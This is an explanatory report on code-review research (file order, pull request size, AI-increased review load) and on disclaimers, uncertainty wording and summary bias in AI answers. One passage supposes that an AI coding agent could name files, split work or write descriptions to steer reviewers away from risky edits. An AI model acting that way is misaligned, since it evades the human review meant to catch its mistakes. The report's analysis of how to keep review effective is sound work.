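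The first bug was in a function that calculated a shop's discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2. Reviewers could notice this "corner case" only by comparing the code with the documentation. The second bug was a missing "break" instruction in the shipping cost calculation, so the program applied two surcharges to British orders instead of one. Programmers who know this common mistake can spot it without understanding the rest of the code.

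| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The 25-percentage-point drop for the corner case is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the 9-point drop for the missing break could easily be (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for bugs that take more effort to find, which is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The results for the missing break are compatible with anything from roughly a 10-point advantage for the last place to a 28-point advantage for the first, and that range includes the 25-point effect seen for the corner case.

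Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This fits attention decrement, though a file can be on the screen while nobody is reading it.

In Shape of Code's reanalysis, having a bug in the first file helped participants find it as much as three extra years of Java experience did. But file position and experience together explained almost none of the variation in who found the bugs.

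### What "64% lower odds" means

Fregnan and colleagues report that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case bug when its file came last than when it came first. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it. With the file first, 34 people found the bug and 22 missed it, which gives odds of 1.55, compared with 18 and 32, or 0.56, with the file last. The share of participants who found the bug fell less, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 41%.

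Later papers confuse the two. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says developers were "64% less likely" to detect defects in the last file, which would mean a fall from 61% to 22%. Elsewhere it says bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected, and *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) repeats this. The correct figure for that comparison is 69%, so the second version is nearly right by accident. Both versions omit that the effect was statistically significant for only one of the two bugs.

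After the review, the researchers showed participants the bugs and asked whether the position of the files had affected their results. For the corner case, 72.6% said it hadn't, and for the missing break, 76.4% said the same. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe about file position and its actual effect.

However, most of these participants could have been right about themselves. Position only has to change the outcome for about one person in four to lower the detection rate from 61% to 36%. The other three would have found or missed the bug regardless of its position. No participant could tell which group they were in, because each saw only one order. If a team asked its reviewers about file order, most would therefore say it made no difference, even if they missed many more bugs in badly placed files.

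### The orders reviewers follow and the orders they want

Reviewers can read the changed files in any order. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, reconstructed the order of reviewers' comments within 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer went back at least once to a file higher in the file list.

The researchers tried to explain these out-of-order reviews with three simple rules. In 20.6% of them, the reviewer commented on the files with the largest changes first. In 17.6%, the reviewer started with the files that most resembled the pull request's title and description. Where a pull request included both tests and other code, the reviewer dealt with all the tests first in 29% of the out-of-order reviews. These figures probably overstate how many reviewers had such a plan, because many reviews covered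 only a few files. A reviewer who comments on two files in reverse alphabetical order will match the largest-first rule about half the time by chance.

Reviewers seem to fall back on the listed order when there is a lot to read. Among out-of-order reviews with comments on three files, 77% began with a file other than the first of the three. Among those with comments on ten files, only 49% began with a file other than the first of the ten. This is discouraging, because a reader's own plan would help most with a long list.

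Bouraffa and colleagues also found that reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the changed files (42.1% compared with 39.0%), and they suggest that tools should encourage this. But a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to break the order, so thoroughness could produce the difference even if reading order had no effect.

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers from 67 countries. About 42% said they followed the alphabetical file order. Of those who rated that order, only 10.2% called it optimal, 53.9% called it suboptimal, and the rest were neutral. Supporters valued its predictability and said it worked well enough for small changes. Critics said it separated code from its tests, and that they sometimes wrote comments they found to be irrelevant several files later.

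When asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs, only about 8% of survey respondents said yes. The abstract reports that 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs, but that figure combines "yes" and "maybe" answers to the same question. The experiment suggests that people can't answer this question reliably, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often file order makes reviewers miss a bug.

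When asked what they would prefer, 489 respondents wanted files sorted by how they depend on each other, 452 wanted them grouped by module, and 405 wanted the most critical changes first. Only 19 wanted the author to choose the order.

### Bugs that surface later

A five-file experiment can't show how much order matters in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, published in September 2026, Rahman and colleagues looked for an effect in 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects. For each changed file, they found the next pull request that changed it and checked its commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with a short message describing it. If a commit changed the file and its message included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug.

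By this measure, the share of files in which reviewers had missed a bug rose from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth place. These rates are high because the researchers counted only files that somebody changed again. The rates measure how often the next change was a bug fix, not how often a reviewed file contains a bug.

The rise is small, at less than 5 percentage points over thirty places. Files with later bug fixes had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. In a sample of 756,814 files, even a difference this small is statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues argue that small effects add up over thousands of pull requests. This is true if position causes the later bugs, but they acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

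Several other things could produce this result. Files with certain names may be more complex or change more often, and the researchers didn't control for either. Pull request size could also explain it. Only pull requests with at least thirty files have a file in thirtieth place, so the figure for that place comes entirely from large pull requests, while the figure for first place comes from pull requests of every size. A later bug fix may also repair an old fault unrelated to the earlier change. The researchers also knew the order in which the tool lists files, but not the order in which reviewers read them.

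Comments didn't appear to prevent later bugs either. Files with a later bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after the researchers allowed for pull request size. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and warn teams not to treat comments as proof of a thorough review.

The warning is sensible, but the result doesn't show that comments are useless. Reviewers probably comment most on files that look risky, and a risky file may have more bugs after a good review than a simple file had before review. Similarly, people who often see a doctor are less healthy on average, even if the doctor helps them. A fair test would take similar files, pick some at random for close review, and compare the bugs that surface later in each group.

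### How large a change should be

The size of a change affects a reviewer, as does the order of its files. In *Does Order Matter?*, each extra file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that a given file would receive any comment. If the extra files caused this, adding ten would reduce the chance of a comment on a file from, say, 30% to about 15%. Part of the reason may be that large pull requests include many routine edits that need no comment.

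The rate of later bug fixes was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change gives reviewers too little context, while a very large one exhausts them. Alternatively, programmers may make many tiny changes to code that already has problems, which then needs further repairs. The drop at ten files is so large that a few unusual projects could be responsible. The researchers don't recommend ten files as a target, and the data give no good reason to adopt one.

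Many teams set a limit in lines of code instead, often a few hundred per review. The usual source for such limits is *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a 2006 book by Jason Cohen, Steven Teleki and Eric Brown, which Rahman and colleagues cite for their own remarks on size. Its publisher, Smart Bear, sold code review software, so the company had a reason to promote code review but no obvious reason to favour one limit over another. The book also predates GitHub, and an exact line limit from that time may not suit other tools, languages and teams.

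The newer data can't confirm or refute a line limit, because they group pull requests by number of files. People probably still review a few hundred lines more carefully than a few thousand, since the share of files with comments falls as pull requests grow. But the number of lines is a poor guide to risk. The corner-case bug in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment was a single missing character, which made a condition "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

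Splitting a change also has a drawback. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tobias Baum and others measured reviewers' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding "delocalized" defects, which reviewers can see only by combining code from different places. The link was weak for other defects.

This suggests that a reviewer can miss such a defect both in a long pull request and in one that has been split. In a long one, the reviewer may have forgotten the first half of the defect by the time the second half appears. If the author splits the change, the halves may be in separate reviews, days apart or with different reviewers. A good split keeps together the code that a reviewer has to compare, even if one of the resulting changes is longer than the team's limit.

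### What the author of a change controls

The tool sorts files by name, so a programmer can influence where a file appears by choosing its name. Fregnan and colleagues moved bugs from first place to last just by renaming files. For example, a new login check will appear near the top of the list if its folder is called "auth", but near the bottom if the folder is called "validation". Moving an existing file this way is harder, because the new name shows up in the review and other code may refer to the old one.

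The author also decides what goes into a pull request. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could surround a risky edit with dozens of harmless ones, much as the property company could pad its report with trivial findings. They could also split the edit across several small pull requests that each look harmless. A programmer may do either innocently, by tidying up nearby files along the way or splitting a feature to meet the team's size limit.

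The change description is the most direct way to steer a reviewer, because the author can use it to say where to start. An honest author also knows better than any sorting rule which parts are difficult. Fregnan and colleagues recommend that authors point out the most challenging parts, either in the description or in comments on their own code. David Bakin, a reader of the Shape of Code post, says he often opens his large pull requests with a list of files in the order people should read them.

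A dishonest author could instead send the reviewer to a well-written file, though it is unclear how much this would distract from the rest. In an experiment by Spadini and others, described by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers who saw a comment about one bug did not overlook other kinds of bugs. The comment even reminded them of a type of bug they didn't usually look for. But that comment pointed to a real problem, and a pointer to flawless code might have a different effect. Conlon's participants, who had much less reason to look around, did pay less attention to everything the message left out.

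An AI agent that writes code also makes all these choices. It can name new files, decide how to divide the work, write the description and suggest where to start reviewing. The studies of file order don't test whether any AI system uses these choices to avoid scrutiny. An agent could also make a change hard to review without trying to avoid scrutiny, for instance by editing thirty files when five would do. Because an agent can rewrite a pull request quickly and with little effort, a team can reasonably ask it for a better arrangement, such as separate pull requests for routine edits and changes in behaviour.

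### More code for each reviewer

AI systems also increase the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached that target in the tenth month, and by the end it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The extra pull requests were also larger than earlier ones.

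Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

Despite this, the company had to undo or repair changes no more often than before. The loss of human scrutiny may have mattered little, perhaps because people saved their effort for difficult changes or because the automated reviews caught the bugs. It is also possible that some of the damage takes longer to appear, or takes forms that these two measures miss, such as code that nobody at the company understands. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

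Open-source projects show a similar but less clear trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects related to AI research, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI. If reviewers have a roughly fixed amount of attention, AI-written code could also reduce the attention that human-written code receives.

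For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Of those asked, 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift could be a good use of limited attention if software reliably catches the smaller mistakes. But a reviewer who thinks mainly about design could easily miss a small mistake like the corner case.

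Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the tools fail to save time. Respondents thought the most helpful things were more support for reviewing from their organization and more checking by authors and automated tools before a person saw the code. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who find reviewing a burden may have been more willing to answer.

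### Changing the order and showing what nobody has read

The most obvious remedy is to put risky files first. Bagirov and colleagues tested a simple version on their old reviews, sorting files from the largest change to the smallest. They scored each order by the position of the first file that had received a comment, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Largest-first scored 0.560 on average and alphabetical order 0.538. The difference was larger for Kotlin files, where largest-first scored 0.538 and alphabetical order 0.448.

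These scores may understate the benefit, because the original reviewers saw the files alphabetically and so commented more on the early ones. But nobody in this study reviewed code in the new order. An author can also easily defeat the rule by keeping a dangerous edit short. The rule would have given no priority to the single missing character in the corner case.

According to Bouraffa and colleagues, Olewicki and others tested a program that used language models to predict which files would need comments or revisions and listed those first. The new order led to 23% more comments than the alphabetical one in an evaluation with 29 expert reviewers, who also became somewhat better at picking out the files that needed attention. This is the most direct evidence that reordering helps, but the group was small, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs. Reviewers who came to trust such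 a list might also neglect the files at the bottom, which would make the program's mistakes more harmful.

Grouping files by dependency puts a function next to the code that uses it and the tests that check it, so reviewers have less to remember. Baum's results on working memory suggest this should help with delocalized defects. Grouping was also the most popular option in the survey. But Fregnan and colleagues point out that grouping rules don't determine which group comes first. The last group might still get the least attention, and these studies don't measure whether grouping helps reviewers find more bugs.

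A team with two reviewers could have them read the files in opposite orders. Suppose each reviewer has a 61% chance of finding a bug in the first file they read and a 36% chance in the last, as with the corner case, and that they work independently. If both read alphabetically, the chance that at least one finds the bug is 85% in the first file but only 59% in the last. If they read in opposite directions, it is 75% for both files. The average hardly changes, but an author no longer gains by putting a bug at the end. As in the earlier model of the property company, an author could still use the middle of the list, and reading backwards may make the code harder to follow.

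Rahman and colleagues also propose coverage indicators, which show which files a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed, commented on or left untouched. A team could refuse to merge a pull request until a reviewer had opened every file. This rule would work against an author who hides an edit at the bottom of the list, whatever order the tool uses, and the team wouldn't have to predict where the bugs are. The official's equivalent would be a record showing that nobody had opened the page with the fire door.

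But an indicator can only record behaviour, and a hurried reviewer can open every file and tick every box without reading the code. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, most participants who had the corner case in the last file missed it, although that file was on their screens for several minutes on average. The indicators would probably help most where reviewers now skip files entirely. Rahman and colleagues haven't tested them, and a trial would need to count the bugs people find, because reviewers could easily raise their coverage by clicking faster.

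## Caveats and uncertainty statements in AI answers

Companies that show AI-written answers decide where to put the warning that an answer may be wrong. In February 2026 the Guardian reported on where Google puts this warning in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to the article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google showed no disclaimer when a health summary first appeared. People had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer text to find, in smaller, lighter type, advice to consult a professional and a warning that AI responses may include mistakes.

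If one person in five clicked the button and half of those read to the end, 10% would see the disclaimer. These figures are invented, but the real share is probably low, because people have little reason to continue past a summary that seems complete. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher quoted in the article, said such a summary creates a sense of reassurance that discourages further searching or scrolling.

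Google did not dispute the placement. A spokesperson replied that the summaries frequently mention seeking medical attention in their text, "when appropriate", but the article gives no figure for how often. Such advice reaches more people than a disclaimer behind a button, but it doesn't warn them that the summary may be wrong. ETV Bharat's *Google Pulls AI Overviews For Some Health Queries After Accuracy Concerns* (2026) describes a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of the right advice. These patients already have doctors, so "see a doctor" would give them no reason to doubt the sentence about fat.

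That example came from an earlier Guardian investigation. In January 2026, after the investigation came out, Google stopped showing summaries for some health searches, such as the normal range for a liver blood test, but kept them for others, such as normal blood pressure. Google doesn't appear to have announced a new position for the disclaimer since the February article. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the disclaimer to be the first thing people see, in type as large as the rest of the answer. More people would then see it, but they might not read the answer any more carefully.

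### Three places for a caveat

A company can attach a caveat to the page, to the answer or to a particular claim. A page can carry a fixed disclaimer, while a statement at the start or end of an answer, such as "I'm not sure, but", can vary with the question. A mark on a claim, such as red shading or the word "probably", shows which part may be wrong.

In the property company's report, the fixed disclaimer would be a printed footer with a warning that inspections can miss faults. A statement about the whole report might be that the inspector was short of time. A mark on the claim would be a note beside the fire door entry that nobody had tried to open the door.

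The footer can't help the official choose which finding to check, because it applies equally to all ten. It might still make the official more careful, since Conlon's participants responded to reminders of things they already knew. The note beside the door is much more useful if the inspector knew what hadn't been tested. An AI system often can't identify which of its claims are wrong, so a caveat on a specific claim may be on the wrong one.

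### A disclaimer compared with highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with highlighting in an online experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered each question without help, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and answered again. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

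One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a final sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw the model's uncertain words in colour, with red for words the model had given a probability below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. For a fourth group, the advice only implied the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

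| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Ignored it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer at the end | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but it may also have made them less likely to follow right advice. The disclaimer seemed to help people do both. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because their results table contains 36 such comparisons, and one or two could easily reach this level by chance. No version reliably improved the ratio in the jar task, and none reliably made people's final answers more accurate in either task.

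The disclaimer may have looked more effective in this setting than it would elsewhere, because participants had already thought about each question and saw the same sentence only four times, too few to grow tired of it. But the researchers had also asked participants not to look anything up, which put the disclaimer at a disadvantage because they couldn't do what it recommended.

Highlighting worked better in a study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), where people using an AI search tool detected more errors and made more accurate decisions when colours showed how confident the system was. The task may explain the difference. In a factual search, the doubtful word may be the number a person needs, while in a logical argument the doubtful words may be scattered through the reasoning. A low probability doesn't always mean that a claim is doubtful, because the probability may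 be split between two words with the same meaning.

Marks on individual claims can have side effects too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could check them by searching the web or opening links. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

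Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram made them check other sources less. The bar and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and no display reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were safe, or felt that the diagram made further checking unnecessary. Either inference would be risky, since Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often give wrong answers a low uncertainty score.

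The displays differed in format as well as detail, so the diagram itself may have discouraged checking, regardless of what its scores referred to. With only about 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

### Putting doubt into words

An AI system can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The engine was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half its answers contained a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases instead, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A control group saw the answers without these phrases.

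People who saw the first-person wording agreed with the engine less often and gave more correct answers than the control group. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were more accurate because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that "I'm" made the difference, because two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

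The researchers randomly chose which questions got the expression of doubt, so it carried little information about which answers were wrong. It could still help because participants were free to use other sources. Checking an answer takes a few minutes, but it may correct a wrong answer and usually won't change a right one. Bo's participants couldn't check anything, which may be why greater caution was less useful to them. If so, a caveat works best beside a link or another quick way to check the claim.

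### Top, bottom, bold or small

Neither experiment tested Bishop's proposal to move a disclaimer to the top. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimer positions directly in a small exploratory study. Fifty-two people each read about ten short passages on finance, health or AI, yielding 378 usable sets of ratings. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one above the text, below it in bold, or below it in ordinary type. For each passage, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

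| Disclaimer | Number of ratings | Average reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.12 |
| Below the text, ordinary type | 99 | 3.23 |
| Above the text | 94 | 3.26 |
| Below the text, bold | 86 | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but they could still be large enough to be useful. If we treat the ratings as independent, the rough 95% range is −0.2 to +0.5 points for the advantage of bold over ordinary type, and −0.3 to +0.4 for the advantage of the top position over the bottom. The true ranges are uncertain because each person gave several ratings.

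A more serious problem is that people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average. Some may have chosen a middling number out of habit, or remembered a disclaimer from an earlier passage. Whatever the reason, most of the score seems unrelated to the disclaimer in front of the participant, so the scale is a poor way to compare positions.

Todkar had also removed a red border from the top disclaimer after a pilot test, because it was visually distracting. A warning has to distract people a little to be noticed, so the study may have underestimated how well a top disclaimer can work. For the passages about AI, the top disclaimer scored 3.11. Todkar sees this as possible evidence of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard banner. The evidence is very weak, because the score is almost identical to the 3.12 for no disclaimer.

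Researchers could test disclaimer placement by assigning positions at random, mixing right and wrong answers, and recording which answers people verify. This would be a better test than eye-tracking alone, which would show whether people look at a disclaimer in each position, as it did for search results, but not whether they believe the answer less or check it more.

### How often models give medical disclaimers

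A disclaimer's position matters only if the answer includes one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. They found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 release, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. They ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released.

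The decline was less regular than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medicines. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57% of answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers in answers about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models they tested on images, gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

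The count also depends on what qualifies as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. They excluded advice to consult a doctor, the kind of caution Google says its summaries contain. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counts both and reports that 99% of answers contained one or the other.

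Definitions don't explain every difference, however. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* uses a definition close to Sharma's and reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues tested versions of the same model and found disclaimers in at most 12% of their answers about mammograms. The wording of the questions or the way researchers accessed the model may explain the gap. Sharma's team used a programming interface, and answers in an app might differ.

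Some newer models give disclaimers often, but unevenly. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* covers ten AI systems that answered 25 written questions and five image questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of the written answers and 28% of the image answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave one in every written answer and in none of its image answers. Someone used to the warning might take its absence to mean that the image answer was more reliable.

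That would make sense only if models gave more disclaimers when their answers were riskier. Sharma's data give some sign of this, since models gave more disclaimers for images that showed likely cancer or pneumonia than for healthy or benign ones. But the seriousness of a condition doesn't show whether the answer about it is bad. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tests the link between disclaimers and risky answers directly, using ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with the share that could cause harm. Ten cases are few, but patients shouldn't treat a missing disclaimer as a sign of safety.

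### Why models rarely express doubt

A model could do better than a standard disclaimer by expressing doubt only when it had reason to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that nine models from 2023 seldom did so. When the models were just asked multiple-choice questions, only 5% of their answers expressed any certainty or doubt. With various prompts designed to draw out such expressions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were wrong 47% of the time and the doubtful ones 68%, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy.

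Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI assistant's answer about an obscure capital city or look it up later. The participants saw only the opening words of the answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, or plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. People apparently read an answer as confident when it doesn't mention uncertainty.

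A few confident mistakes can also lower people's scores later on. In another version of the game, people gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Five of the first twenty answers were confident but wrong. Players' scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the assistant's wording had become reliable.

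The researchers trace much of this overconfidence to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Zhou and colleagues found that the people who made the comparisons were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on their choices therefore tends to remove caveats from the model's answers, even if nobody wants to hide anything from users.

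To correct this, developers would need to reward doubt that matches the model's chance of being wrong. If they rewarded every expression of doubt, a model could score well by adding "I'm not sure" to everything.

### How much "probably" reveals

Newer models still don't use words of doubt consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They checked whether a model used a word like "probably" for about the same level of confidence each time, even if people use the word differently.

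To measure confidence in a sentence s, they asked the model the same question K more times and had another model look for contradictions:

confidence(s) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict s) / K

If a model writes "It is probably a virus" and two of ten new answers contradict this, the model's confidence in the sentence is 0.8. Averaging this confidence over every sentence with "probably" in its answers to a set of questions gives the model's usual confidence when it uses the word on those questions.

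Within the same set of questions, that level predicted GPT-5's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied it to a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.26. The increase was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.08 to 0.12, but every model did worse when the questions changed. A person who has learned how much to trust "probably" in a model's answers about history could easily be misled by the same word in its answers about medicine.

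Most models ranked their expressions of confidence in a fairly similar order from one set of questions to another. Much of this agreement came from including sentences with no expression of doubt in the rankings. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. So readers may learn something about a model's confidence from whether it expresses doubt, but often much less from whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

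A model that repeats the same mistake in all ten new answers gets a confidence of 1 by this measure, so even perfectly consistent wording doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

### Warning fatigue and the look of honesty

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Putting one on every answer risks warning fatigue, in which people see a warning so often that they stop noticing it or taking it seriously. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted by the Guardian, argues that disclaimers disrupt people's automatic trust in an answer. Disclaimers probably do this best the first few times a person sees them.

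Suppose 50 out of 1,000 health answers are wrong. If all 1,000 have a disclaimer, a person who heeds it and checks will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and may reasonably stop checking. If a company could instead put warnings on only 100 risky answers that included half the errors, one warning in four would be justified. But the other 900 answers would still contain 25 errors, and the results on plain statements suggest that people would readily trust those answers. A company that warns selectively therefore has to be good at predicting its system's mistakes.

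Bo and colleagues suggest varying how a disclaimer appears in a conversation, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. They didn't test either idea over weeks of use, which is when fatigue would matter most. A legal rule on prominence, like the one for company earnings, could require a larger warning, but people could still get used to it.

A disclaimer may even increase trust. One of Todkar's participants wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". The evidence is written comments, so it shows that some people react this way but not how many.

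It makes sense to trust a person more when they volunteer a specific weakness. An inspector who writes "I could not open the cupboard under the stairs" gives the reader something to check and a reason to believe the rest of the report. A fixed disclaimer doesn't justify more trust, because a company can print it under every answer, good or bad. A careless company could still gain trust from a disclaimer that was meant to make readers cautious.

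Outsiders can't easily find out how often any of this happens. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. Google could show its disclaimer at the top for a random half of users and count how many in each half open another source. Independent researchers can imitate this with volunteers on a mock search page, but people who know they are in an experiment may read a warning more carefully than someone who is ill and in a hurry.

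## What AI summaries put first and leave out

Leaving a finding out of a summary can hide it more than placing it last in a full report, because someone who reads only the summary never sees it. Suppose the official asks an AI system for a three-sentence summary of the property company's ten findings, and opens the full report only one time in ten. Even if the official finds the fire door 60% of the time after opening the report, a summary that omits the door cuts the overall chance of finding it to 6%, compared with 12% for a door in tenth place in the earlier model.

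When an AI summary leaves out a fact, the effect can be the same as if the company had omitted it from the document or put it in an annex that nobody opens. The order in which the company presents information may influence what the model selects, and that selection influences the official. If models tend to overlook certain parts of a document, a company that knows this can use those parts for information it doesn't want the official to notice.

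### Scoring changes in sentiment and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini, a fifth model, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing score is the share of the n summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

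φ = (number of summaries with a changed label) / n

For the primacy score, the researchers cut each source into equal thirds and measured how close the summary was in meaning to each one. A program turned every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. If s_b is the summary's similarity to the beginning and s_m its similarity to the middle, the score is

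ψ = (number of summaries with s_b > s_m + 0.05) / n

Suppose a summary of the inspection report has a similarity of 0.86 to the first third, 0.80 to the middle third and 0.84 to the last third. The gap between the first two figures is 0.06, so the summary counts towards the primacy score. If its similarity to the middle third were 0.83, the gap would be 0.03 and the summary wouldn't count. The calculation doesn't use the last third, which includes the fire door (finding 9 of 10), so a summary could leave the fire door out without raising the score.

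Averaged over the four models and both kinds of text, sentiment changed in 21.86% of cases and the primacy score was 5.94%. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the version published that December, reports higher averages of 26.42% and 10.12%. The increase comes entirely from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two models released in 2025 that the team added after a peer reviewer asked about them.

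| Model | Sentiment changed (reviews) | Sentiment changed (interviews) | Primacy (reviews) | Primacy (interviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

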